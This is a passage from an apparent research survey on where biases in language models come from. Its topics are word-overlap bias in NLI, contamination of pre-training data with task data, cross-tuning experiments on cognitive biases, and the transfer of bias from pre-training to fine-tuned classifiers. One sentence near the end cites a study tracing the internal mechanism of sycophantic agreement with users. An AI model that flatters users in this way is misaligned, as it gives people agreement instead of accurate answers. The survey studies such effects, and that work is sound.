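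The model must also have some ability to do the task. If d' is near 0 at every level, a flat c may mean only that the model's answers did not depend on the sentences. The researcher should then try a more capable base model or a clearer prompt before concluding anything.

Different pairs can differ in more than their overlap, so a stricter test changes the overlap within a single pair. Naik and colleagues, cited by McCoy and colleagues, added "and true is true" to hypotheses, which lowers the overlap without changing the correct label. But the added text can itself cause errors. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4's accuracy on MNLI pairs fell from 85.6% to 67.4% when premises contained five repetitions of phrases such as "red is red". Rewriting hypotheses with synonyms avoids these odd phrases, but people then have to check that each rewritten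 pair keeps its label.

### Overlap in large models

Yuan and colleagues also gave HANS to chat models, both without worked examples and with three MNLI examples in the prompt. On the lexical overlap group, some models changed as sharply as BERT had, although the examples did not alter their weights:

| Model | Entailed / non-entailed pairs right, no examples | Entailed / non-entailed pairs right, three examples | Ordinary MNLI pairs right, three examples |
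|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 66.9% / 40.7% | 100% / 3.6% | 57.8% |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 75.4% / 41.7% | 100% / 0.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.5% / 83.8% | 93.3% / 38.7% | 61.7% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 76.9% / 40.0% | 66.5% / 75.3% | 40.2% |
| GPT-4 | 96.7% / 100% | 96.7% / 99.3% | 83.9% |

The last column helps distinguish the two kinds of bias. ChatGLM3's 35.6% on ordinary pairs is close to what a model would score by always answering "entailment", so a label prior could explain its HANS result. Llama 2 Chat 70B still got 57.8% of ordinary pairs right, so its preference for "entailment" must depend on the input. Yuan and colleagues chose the three examples at random, and the examples' labels may explain why Llama 2 Chat 7B moved in the opposite direction.

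The effect is smaller in newer models, but it has not gone. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, drew 3,000 MNLI pairs with an overlap above 0.8 and 3,000 with an overlap below 0.2, with the three labels equally common in each set. GPT-5.1 answered:

| GPT-5.1's answers | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High overlap | 43.1% | 21.4% | 35.4% |
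| Low overlap | 31.6% | 37.2% | 31.2% |
| True share in both sets | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

This is close to the test described above, with two levels of overlap and one prompt. The rate of "entailment" answers rose by 11.5 percentage points from low to high overlap. At low overlap, the model overused "neutral", a mild version of the reverse bias. Some of the gap may come from labeling errors in MNLI. Balancing the labels requires using many examples of rare combinations, such as neutral pairs with high overlap, and Rajaee and colleagues warn that such pairs are especially likely to be mislabeled in SNLI.

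Sun and colleagues also combined five features that favour "entailment" in one set of pairs, including high overlap, a short hypothesis and words such as "might". The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 63.4% even when it reasoned before answering. But all the neutral pairs in that set depend on a debatable convention. For example, a premise that Alex did something is paired with a hypothesis that "he" did it, and the correct answer is "neutral" because Alex might be a woman. A model that takes "he" to be Alex and makes no other mistakes would score 67%, so the low scores on this set are weak evidence of an overlap bias.

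Overlap can also make a model look more capable than it is. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) finds that large models do worse on inferences from metaphors when the two sentences in a pair share less wording, and suggests that overlap explains much of their success on the easier pairs. The paper measures overlap by the number of edits needed to turn one sentence into the other. That number also grows with sentence length, and the models did worse on longer sentences too.

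None of these studies of large models tests a base model at different levels of word overlap. The 11.5-point gap in GPT-5.1 could therefore have arisen in pre-training, in mid-training on task-like data or in post-training.

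## Checking whether the pre-trained model has already seen the task

A zero-shot probe of a base model directly tests whether a bias was present before fine-tuning. It can also support the claim that the model learned the bias from ordinary text, meaning text that nobody wrote or arranged as labelled examples, but only if the pre-training data contained no task data. For many recent base models, that condition is either false or impossible to check. If a base model links shared words to "entailment" because MNLI was in its pre-training data, the bias came from labelled examples.

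Researchers call it contamination when test items end up in a model's training data. *Task Contamination* (Li and Flanigan, 2023) uses its title term more broadly, for pre-training data that include training examples of the task. This is the more serious problem for a study of where label bias comes from, because a model could learn the bias from any labelled examples, including ones that share no sentence with the test.

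### How task data gets into pre-training

Some test data enters training data by accident, when web crawlers copy benchmark files from public sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, add that developers may store the test items people send to their models and train later models on them. Li and Flanigan suspect this happened with FOMC, a dataset of central bank statements. FOMC came out after OpenAI had collected the data for its GPT-3 models, yet the later versions did notably well on it, and its creators had tested those models on it before releasing it.

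A model can learn about labels from copies of a task's examples only if the copies include the answers. For SNLI, this means text that contains both sentences and their label. The premises are photo captions that were already public, and a model could read all of them without learning what "entailment" is.

Developers also add such text on purpose. Google's FLAN collection rewrites existing labelled datasets, including SNLI and MNLI, as instructions with answers. Version 1.7 of Dolma, the Allen Institute's open training corpus, contains 52.1 million FLAN documents, according to the corpus's page (Ai2, *Dolma*, 2024). These documents total 16.5 billion tokens, or about 1% of the recommended mix. A line break separates each instruction from its answer, so a FLAN document looks much like a zero-shot prompt followed by the answer.

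### What the OLMo models read before their "base" release

The Allen Institute (Ai2) publishes its training data, so its models show how the practice has changed:

| Model | First stage | Later word-prediction training | Last point before deliberate task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | Dolma 1.5, mostly web text | none | the finished base model |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | Dolma 1.7, about 1% FLAN | 50 billion tokens, with all of FLAN again | none |
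| OLMo 2 | over 95% web text, no FLAN | FLAN and the training set of GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark | end of the first stage |
| Olmo 3 | web pages, scientific PDFs and similar text | FLAN, other instruction data, model-written questions and reasoning | end of the first stage |

OLMo 1.7 is the worst case for studying where label bias comes from, because its training data included FLAN from the first step. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024) also describes a final training stage that used all the available FLAN data. If each token was used once, FLAN made up about a third of that stage.

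OLMo 2 is trained on FLAN only in mid-training, but its first-stage data is not a neutral sample of the web. Nearly all of it comes from DCLM, a web collection filtered with a classifier. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that the classifier's examples of good text were answers from a Reddit forum and an instruction-tuning dataset. This filtering adds no NLI labels, but it favours pages that resemble questions with answers.

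OLMo 2 1B seems to have learned a lot about test formats during mid-training, before its base release. At the end of pre-training, it scored 26.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 26.1% on a set of school science questions. Both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After mid-training, it scored 44.3% and 51.3%. Its scores on two common-sense tests changed by no more than two points. A researcher who tested only the released base model with lettered options would be measuring an ability, and possibly a letter preference, that the model largely acquired in mid-training.

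FLAN may explain little of the improvement during mid-training. In trials with the 7B model, continuing on the original mix while lowering the learning rate raised the average multiple-choice score from 69.6 to 74.0. A mix of better web text and reference works raised it to 75.2, and a similar mix with FLAN and Stack Exchange questions raised it to 74.2. A change across mid-training therefore shows when a bias appeared but not what caused it, because several things change at once in that stage.

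For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues made FLAN about 5% of the mid-training mix and added text written by other models. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced worked reasoning. If those models are biased toward certain answers, Olmo 3 could have picked up the bias from this text, just as earlier Qwen models may have influenced Qwen 2.5.

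Ai2 filtered both mixes. For OLMo 2, it removed FLAN documents if at least 10% of their n-grams (short runs of words) matched an item in its evaluation suite. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found whole validation and test sets written out in templates, and removed more than 60,000 training examples from a single reading benchmark. But the filters cover only the benchmarks Ai2 uses to score its models. None of the ten benchmarks in OLMo 2's main results is an NLI set, so FLAN's SNLI and MNLI examples most likely stayed in.

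Exposure also does not always change behaviour. Ettinger and colleagues found that all of GSM8K had leaked into their data, yet the model did better on that test when they removed the leaked copies. They cite another team's explanation that the copies were formatted differently from the test. If so, a probe worded very differently from FLAN's templates should be less sensitive to what the model learned from them.

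### Models that outsiders cannot inspect

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues looked at the main models of 30 developers in September 2024. Four developers had released their training data, and five had published usable figures on how much their training data overlapped with the test sets of the benchmarks they reported. The other 21 had published too little to judge. Even a good overlap figure is not enough to trace where a label bias came from, because it covers only test data. A model could have read all of MNLI's training pairs and none of its test pairs.

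Some developers withhold the base model too. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no released base version, so nobody outside the company can probe the model as it was before post-training. Outsiders also can't probe the base versions of models available only through a paid interface, such as GPT-5.1.

Indirect tests help only a little. One checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark's items in their original order than in a shuffled one, since a model trained on the file may have memorised the order. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues warn that such methods work only if the text appeared often enough in the training data, and that a developer can train a model not to reveal the text. Li and Flanigan asked models to produce examples of a task from memory, but this works only after instruction tuning, because base models do not follow the request.

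### Giving every model the same task training

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, looked for signs of task data in the behaviour of 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, when developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pre-training, and fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r

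C is the computation spent on pre-training, c is the level of computation below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 math problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and θ shrank to a small value that was not statistically significant. Most of the newer models' advantage had apparently come from earlier training on the task.

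A second experiment separates practice with a format from knowledge of particular test items. Two other benchmarks are usually scored by comparing the probabilities of the complete answers, and newer models had no significant advantage over older ones when scored this way. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the same answers as lettered options, the newer models had a large advantage. On MMLU, the gap between newer and older models disappeared when complete answers were scored instead. Memorised test items would not explain this pattern, because the questions stayed the same.

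The result matters for label priors. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues mention that small models have a particularly strong preference for option A. If one base model shows this preference and another does not, the second may just have been trained on more lettered questions. The difference would then be weak evidence about the ordinary text in either model's training data.

Fine-tuning every model on the same task data before testing is a sensible way to compare abilities, and *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends it as a default. But when the question is where a bias came from, this training removes part of the evidence. Suppose a researcher fine-tunes two base models on MNLI and then finds the same overlap bias in both. The models may have had the bias already, or they may have learned it from MNLI. The training is more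 informative if the two models still differ after enough of it, over several runs. Unequal earlier practice on the task is then a less likely explanation, and something else about the pre-trained models probably matters.

### Labelled pairs written by other models

Researchers can generate task data instead of taking it from a published benchmark. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct nearly the same instructions that SNLI's crowd workers received. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises, which gave 133,629 training pairs per model.

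BERT classifiers that saw only the hypothesis reached between 86% and 96% accuracy on these datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. The models' habits were thus easier to exploit than the crowd workers'. Some of the give-away words were:

| Writer | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | "Humans", "least" | "tall", "sad" | "sleeping", "Nobody" |
| GPT-4 | "outdoors", "individual" | "friends", "enjoying" | "swimming", "pool" |
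| Llama 2 70B Chat | "People", "outdoors" | "Someone", "trying" | "celebrity", "cat" |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | "There", "outdoors" | "may", "friends" | "bench", "not" |

"Someone" appeared in 4,092 of Llama's hypotheses, almost all of them neutral, and it also appears in the prompt's neutral example. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Ten words were enough to classify over 60% of each model's pairs.

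The patterns also overlap with those in SNLI. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's pairs, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. The generating models' hypotheses shared few words with SNLI's for the same premise and label, so the models were not copying. However, Proebsting and Poliak could not rule out that SNLI was in the models' training data.

Such pairs could carry an artifact into a later model's pre-training if a developer publishes them with their labels or adds them to a mid-training mix. The later model would then train on documents that contain a premise, a hypothesis about swimming in a pool, and the word "contradiction". In GPT-4's pairs, 92% of the hypotheses with "swimming" are contradictions, so the model would learn to use "swimming" to predict the label. A zero-shot probe of the new base model would then show a shift towards contradiction whenever "swimming"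 appears, even though the word doesn't signal contradiction in ordinary text. Searching the training data for SNLI's own sentences would not find these pairs, because their sentences are new.

Proebsting and Poliak did not train a later model on their data, so this route is plausible but undemonstrated. It is also unknown how far the bias would spread to other prompts.

### Checks a researcher can run

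The most direct check is to search the training corpus for the test items. *FLUX* (2026) describes an n-gram search of about 62 million pre-training documents, which found 243 containing text from nine benchmarks, none of which was an NLI dataset. For a study of NLI bias, the search should cover both the training and test pairs of SNLI and MNLI. It should then cover template phrases such as "Does the premise entail the hypothesis?", which can reveal labelled pairs from unknown datasets. In either search, a match should count only if the answer appears next to the sentence pair.

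A match is firm evidence, but a search that finds nothing may have missed reworded or reformatted examples. A processing error caused the first version of Ettinger and colleagues' search tool to miss a whole benchmark. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes a search by similarity of meaning, which can catch paraphrases, but it covers only a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pre-training data. A 1% sample of the FLUX documents would contain two or three of the 243 matches.

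Li and Flanigan searched for task wording in the fine-tuning data of two early chat models and checked the matches by hand. In the data for one of them, Vicuna, they found 33 examples from RTE, a small NLI benchmark. Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on RTE than LLaMA, the model it was built from. But it gained almost as much on a question-answering set for which they found no examples, so the 33 examples may not explain the RTE gain.

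Comparing a dataset's release date with the date the model's training data was collected is a check that doesn't require access to the training data. Li and Flanigan tested 12 models on 16 classification datasets, some released before and some after each model's data collection. In 51 model-dataset combinations, the dataset was newer than the model's data and the model could not produce examples of the task. The model did significantly better than always giving the most common label in only one of these combinations. The models were from 2020 to 2023, and current ones handle unfamiliar tasks far better, so this figure is out of date.

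To study where the bias comes from, a researcher would compare its size, rather than accuracy, in models from before and after a dataset's release. Newer models also differ in size, data and training method, so a change in bias could have many causes. NLI datasets have been public since the 2000s, so hardly any model trained on web text predates the task, even if it predates MNLI.

Testing a model on newly written items is a strong check on its accuracy, because it cannot have memorised the answers. The results are only weak evidence of where a bias came from, since the model may have learned it from other examples of the task, as when BERT carried over an overlap bias from MNLI to HANS.

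Early checkpoints address the problem more directly if the developer has released them and added task data only late in training. With OLMo 2, a researcher can run the same prompts on the checkpoints from the end of the first stage and after mid-training. The 1B model is the simplest case because it went through mid-training in one run, while the larger models are averages of several runs (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). A bias already present at the end of the first stage cannot come from the FLAN data in mid-training, but it could come from benchmark files on the web.

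The reverse result, a bias that first appears after mid-training, is harder to interpret because an early checkpoint may be unable to do the task. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports that a model became competent at recalling facts by sentence completion at step 70,000, by multiple choice at step 99,000, and by verification only at the checkpoint after long-context training. NLI resembles verification more than completion, so the bias may have been present earlier in a form that the prompt could not detect.

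### Which base models can support the stronger claim

The checks rarely prove that a model saw no task data, but they do show which models are less likely to have seen it. BERT is among the safest, since it was pre-trained on books and Wikipedia. RoBERTa was also trained on web pages, which may include stray benchmark files, but it appeared two years before FLAN. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider the Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models, unlikely to contain much task data. The original OLMo 7B and the first-stage checkpoints of OLMo 2 have the further advantage that anyone can search their training text. If one of these models shows a label bias across many prompts, the bias most likely comes from ordinary text.

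*RBCorr* found that the Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Falcon 3 base models prefer "No" and option "1". This supports only the weaker claim that the bias existed before post-training. Outsiders cannot search the pre-training data, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that Meta and Google chose the data mixes for Llama 3 and the first Gemma partly by testing them on benchmarks.

Task data can hide a label bias as well as create one. In *RBCorr*, instruction-tuned models were less biased than their base versions, so instruction data in mid-training might have the same effect. A modern base model that shows no label prior may therefore have had one a hundred billion tokens earlier in training.

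## Exchanging the fine-tuning data between two models

Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version cannot settle where a bias came from, even when the base model has seen no task data. A bias that appears only after fine-tuning, as BERT's overlap bias did, may be new, or fine-tuning may have brought out a latent bias.

For example, Itzhak and colleagues tested OLMo 7B for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The model has to label arguments "valid" or "invalid", so this is a feature-triggered label bias, with believability as the feature. One measure, belief-invalid, is the share of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions that the model rejects, minus the share of invalid arguments about made-up things that it rejects. The base model scored 0.00 and the instruction-tuned version 0.53. Either the instruction data taught OLMo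 to rely on believability, or OLMo already tended to rely on it but could not do the task well enough for the tendency to show.

### A two-by-two design

Itzhak and colleagues devised *cross-tuning* to separate these possibilities. They take two pre-trained models whose developers tuned them on different instruction data, and tune each model on both datasets. The four combinations give two averages for any bias:

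effect of the model = average score of model A's two versions − average score of model B's two versions

effect of the data = average score of the two versions tuned on dataset A − average score of the two tuned on dataset B

If the bias comes from pre-training, the effect of the model should be large and the effect of the data close to zero. If it comes from the instruction data, the reverse should hold. The two may also interact, so that a dataset raises the bias in one model and lowers it in the other.

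The models were OLMo 7B, which Ai2 had tuned on the Tulu-2 collection, and Google's T5-11B, which is called Flan-T5 after tuning on Flan. Both have public data and training recipes, and tuning had shifted some of their biases in opposite directions. For example, on belief-valid, the matching measure for valid arguments, the tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and Flan-T5 scored 0.50.

To reduce computation, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, about the size of Tulu-2. They produced 12 models by tuning each combination three times with different random seeds, which set the order of the examples and the starting values of the added weights.

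Matched pairs of prompts tested the models for 32 cognitive biases. In the anchoring test, one prompt asks what share of a budget the model would allocate. The other first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74%, then asks the same question. The score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to between −1 and 1. A positive score means a bias in the direction that psychologists find in people.

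Three of the biases illustrate the three possible outcomes. The first four columns of figures are averages over the seeds, and the effects follow from them:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan | Effect of the model (OLMo − T5) | Effect of the data (Tulu-2 − Flan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-valid | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.31 | 0.00 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.24 |
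| Mental accounting | −0.21 | 0.14 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.13 |

Belief-valid depends almost entirely on the pre-trained model. Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, depends on the fine-tuning data. All six copies tuned on Tulu-2 scored higher than all six tuned on Flan, although the original OLMo, which Ai2 also tuned on Tulu-2, scored only −0.02. For mental accounting, treating money differently according to arbitrary categories, Flan produced a higher score than Tulu-2 in OLMo and a lower one in T5. A general claim about where bias comes from therefore has to be based on all 32 biases together.

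### Variation between seeds

Some scores varied widely between copies that differed only in their seed. For status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three copies of OLMo tuned on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. For bias towards one's own group, the copies of T5 tuned on Flan scored −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67. Averaged over the 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds was about 0.10 for these OLMo copies and 0.13 for the T5 copies.

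Itzhak and colleagues count a score as neutral if it lies within 0.088 of zero. They base this margin on the number of test cases, which is 1,000 for most biases, and do not account for variation between seeds.

Averaging over seeds recovers part of the pattern. Across the biases, the three-seed averages correlate with the scores of the original, fully tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues call these correlations strong, but the averages account for only 24% and 35% of the variation in the original scores. Each original model is a single run, so some of the mismatch must come from chance variation in the original scores. Three seeds are also few, given that McCoy and colleagues needed 100 runs of BERT to show how widely its accuracy on swapped sentences could vary.

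### How tightly the models cluster

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. They grouped the points either by pre-trained model or by instruction data and calculated how well each grouping fitted, using the *silhouette score*. For each model, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its own group and *b* its average distance to those in the other group. Then:

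silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The score for a grouping is the average over all models. It approaches 1 if the groups are compact and far apart, and is 0 if the models are on average no closer to their own group than to the other.

| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 biases | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
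| By pre-trained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.006 |

Grouping by pre-trained model fits best, but the clusters are weak. Models that shared pre-training were only 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models that shared instruction data were 4% closer. For 30 of the biases, the last column uses a separate score for each of 200 scenarios. With these scores, grouping by instruction data also fits significantly better than chance, so the data did have some effect.

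A clustering algorithm that had no information about the models' origins grouped all but two of them by pre-trained model, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident of the silhouette score. The significance test is less convincing because it shuffles the models as if they were independent, when they come from only four combinations of pre-trained model and fine-tuning data. Four combinations can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the grouping by pre-trained model would rank first by chance one time in three.

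Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The silhouette score was 0.096 when the models were grouped by pre-trained model, 0.014 when grouped by instruction data and −0.001 when grouped at random. The earlier pattern therefore also appears in fully fine-tuned models, but six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible split would arise by chance one time in ten.

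### What the effect of the model includes

OLMo and T5 differ in much more than their pre-training text. T5 has 11 billion parameters and separate parts for reading the input and writing the answer, while OLMo has 7 billion parameters and a single part that does both by predicting the next word. Cross-tuning groups all of these differences under "pre-training". Llama 2 and Mistral are much more similar in design, so the result for that pair is better evidence that the training text matters, but the models' developers have not released that text.

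The low-rank tuning may also have exaggerated the influence of pre-training, because the less tuning changes a model, the more its scores will depend on its pre-training. The T5 copies tuned on Flan averaged 0.10 on belief-valid, where the original Flan-T5 scored 0.50, and 0.19 on favouring one's own group, where the original scored 0.90. Itzhak and colleagues had checked that their copies recovered at least 85% of the original models' gains on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, but a copy can evidently gain most of the knowledge without gaining much of the bias.

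The result also depends on how different the two datasets are. The Tulu-2 mixture includes some Flan examples and some ShareGPT conversations, so both experiments exchanged partly overlapping data. Exchanging datasets with opposite patterns could have produced a larger effect.

Finally, cross-tuning can explain differences between the tuned models, but it cannot detect an effect that both datasets share. Belief-invalid rose from 0.00 to 0.53 in OLMo and from 0.03 to 0.39 in T5 when their developers tuned them. If instruction tuning on any dataset caused such a rise, all four combinations would show it, and the calculated effect of the data would be zero even though tuning had changed both models from their base versions.

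### Biases that grow with instruction tuning

The comparison with base models gives a very different impression. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, measured belief bias and the certainty effect, which is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one worth more on average:

| Bias score | GPT-3, base | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned |
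|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief-valid | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief-invalid | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

They concluded that instruction tuning introduces such biases or amplifies existing ones, and left open whether the biases begin in pre-training. They also tested base and tuned models differently. For base models, they compared the probabilities of the listed answers, using a nearly empty prompt to correct them. For tuned models, they read the generated text. A small trial of the first method on tuned models gave similar results, so the difference in method probably does not explain the gap.

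A base model can score near zero because its answers don't depend on the question. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of a question scores exactly zero, regardless of how it would answer if it understood them. In another of their tests, the base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time. Belief bias also rose with accuracy at judging arguments across the three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models they compared, which suggests that a model needs some ability at the task before it can show the bias.

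A zero-shot probe can miss a bias. When the prompt included a few examples of unrelated choices, such as between a white shirt and a black one, the base Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-tuned model's. Its weights had not changed, and the examples contained no gambles. The other base models still scored low with such examples, so we cannot assume that the zero-shot probe missed a bias in them too.

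### Can latent bias be tested?

Itzhak and colleagues infer latent bias from cross-tuning but do not measure it in the base models. They assume that pre-training creates it and that the seed affects only the observed bias. If the only evidence for a latent bias is that tuned copies of a model resemble each other, "latent bias" is just another name for that resemblance. An independent test has to find the bias in the base model itself.

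One such test is to add examples to the prompt, and another is to look for the tendency in the model's internal activations, as Gupta and colleagues did for misleading cues. Most base models rarely followed the cues, so there were too few cases to learn from. The researchers instead tested whether the base model's activations distinguished questions on which the tuned model had switched its answer from those on which it had not. They repeated the test without the cue in case the two sets of questions differed in difficulty.

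They scored the separation from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). In the four families whose base models rarely followed cues, adding the cue improved the separation by only 0.01 to 0.09. In tuned models, the separation was 0.20 to 0.31 above that of a random direction. The base models' gain was largest when the user suggested an answer, at 0.17, and averaged 0.03 for five other cues.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) searched models for the internal components that carry a user's stated opinion. The ten strongest early components in the instruction-tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same components in the base model. The paper concludes that post-training amplifies an existing mechanism rather than creating it. This fits the trace that Gupta and colleagues found for suggested answers.

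Such tests can support a claim of latent bias, but a negative result cannot rule it out, since the tendency may take a form that the test does not detect. A positive result is not conclusive either, because a base model may encode that the user suggested C without tending to answer C, and fine-tuning could then add that tendency.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

The main evidence that task data matter more comes from classifiers. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested the *bias transfer hypothesis*, the theory that social biases from pre-training carry over into a model's behaviour after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on two tasks, identifying a person's occupation from an online biography with the pronouns removed and recognising toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

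Before fine-tuning, they measured bias by comparing "he" and "she" in sentences such as "she is a surgeon", and by checking how negative RoBERTa's completions were for sentences about groups such as gay people or Muslims. After fine-tuning, they measured how often the classifier recognised surgeons and other professionals described with each pronoun, and how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mention a group.

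Altering the pre-trained model had little effect on the bias after fine-tuning. A method for removing gender associations reduced the bias before fine-tuning, but afterwards the model still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when their biographies used "he" as when they used "she". A RoBERTa fine-tuned from random weights, without pre-training, showed nearly the same pattern across occupations as the pre-trained model, with a correlation of 0.93. For toxicity, the correlation across groups was 0.64, although the model without pre-training was much less accurate, at 67.4% against 94.3%.

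Steed and colleagues then estimated how much each stage contributes, with a regression of this form:

log(final bias) = β₁ × bias before fine-tuning + β₂ × bias in the task data + other factors

When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10 percentage points higher, the classifier's relative success on them was 6.5% higher. Reducing the bias present before fine-tuning by as much as the removal method did for nurses changed that success by only 0.5%. In the toxicity task, false alarms were 6.3% more frequent when the share of a group's mentions that were toxic was 10 points higher, and 3.7% more frequent when negative associations before fine-tuning were higher by a typical amount.

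Those figures combine results from the ordinary RoBERTa and many altered versions. In the ordinary RoBERTa, the toxicity coefficients correspond to 6.5% for the task data and 5.9% for the earlier bias, so the two are almost equally important. The evidence that task data dominate is much stronger for occupations than for toxicity.

Another of their experiments forms a two-by-two design of its own. They removed every comment that mentions one of the groups from the toxicity data, then fine-tuned models with and without pre-training. The table gives the correlation between each model's pattern of false alarms and that of the ordinary classifier:

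| | All comments kept | Comments mentioning the groups removed |
|---|---|---|
| With pre-training | 1 (the ordinary classifier) | 0.93 |
| Without pre-training | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Only removing both sources eliminated the pattern. The pre-trained model labelled the word "gay" on its own as toxic, and Steed and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the web how people use the word. Either source can therefore produce the pattern by itself. A researcher who removes only one, whether the pre-training or the task examples, may conclude that it did not matter.

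### Changing the text and keeping the model

Cross-tuning compares models that differ in both architecture and pre-training text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* by starting each version from the same RoBERTa model. They continued its pre-training on left-leaning or right-leaning news or Reddit posts, then fine-tuned all the versions on the same data to recognise hate speech and false news.

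RoBERTa's political leaning scores came from a 62-statement questionnaire, based on the words it chose for the blank in "I ____ with this statement". The scores ranged from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03. Most other shifts were small, and more text or longer training did not push the models to the extremes.

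The classifiers' overall scores hardly differed, but their scores for hate speech against particular groups did:

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Right-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 88.8 | 89.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| White people | 86.2 | 86.4 | 85.1 | 86.9 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

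Left-leaning text made the classifiers one or two points better at recognising hate speech against black and LGBTQ+ people. Right-leaning text usually helped them recognise hate speech against white people and men, but the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four for men. Feng and colleagues also found that the models judged false news from the opposing side's media more strictly.

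This is the best-controlled evidence here that pre-training text can affect a classifier after fine-tuning, because the starting model, task data and settings were the same. However, the effects are small, and the training on partisan text came immediately before fine-tuning. The same text might have had a weaker influence if it had been spread through the original pre-training.

### Why the studies disagree

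Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because the studies make different comparisons. *Instructed to Bias* compares tuned models with base models, while cross-tuning compares tuned models with each other. Instruction tuning could raise a bias in every model, with pre-training determining how much it rises in each.

The task data also differ in how directly they relate to the bias. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of labelled examples of the decision they tested. General instruction data probably contain few questions about anchoring or status quo bias, so the pre-trained model's tendencies can have more influence. Label bias in an NLI classifier is closer to the first case, since every MNLI pair has one of the labels in question.

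The amount of fine-tuning also matters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. Reward models score answers during preference training. When given a prompt for "the greatest thing ever" in one word, the Llama-based models tended to favour words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom", while the Gemma-based ones tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love".

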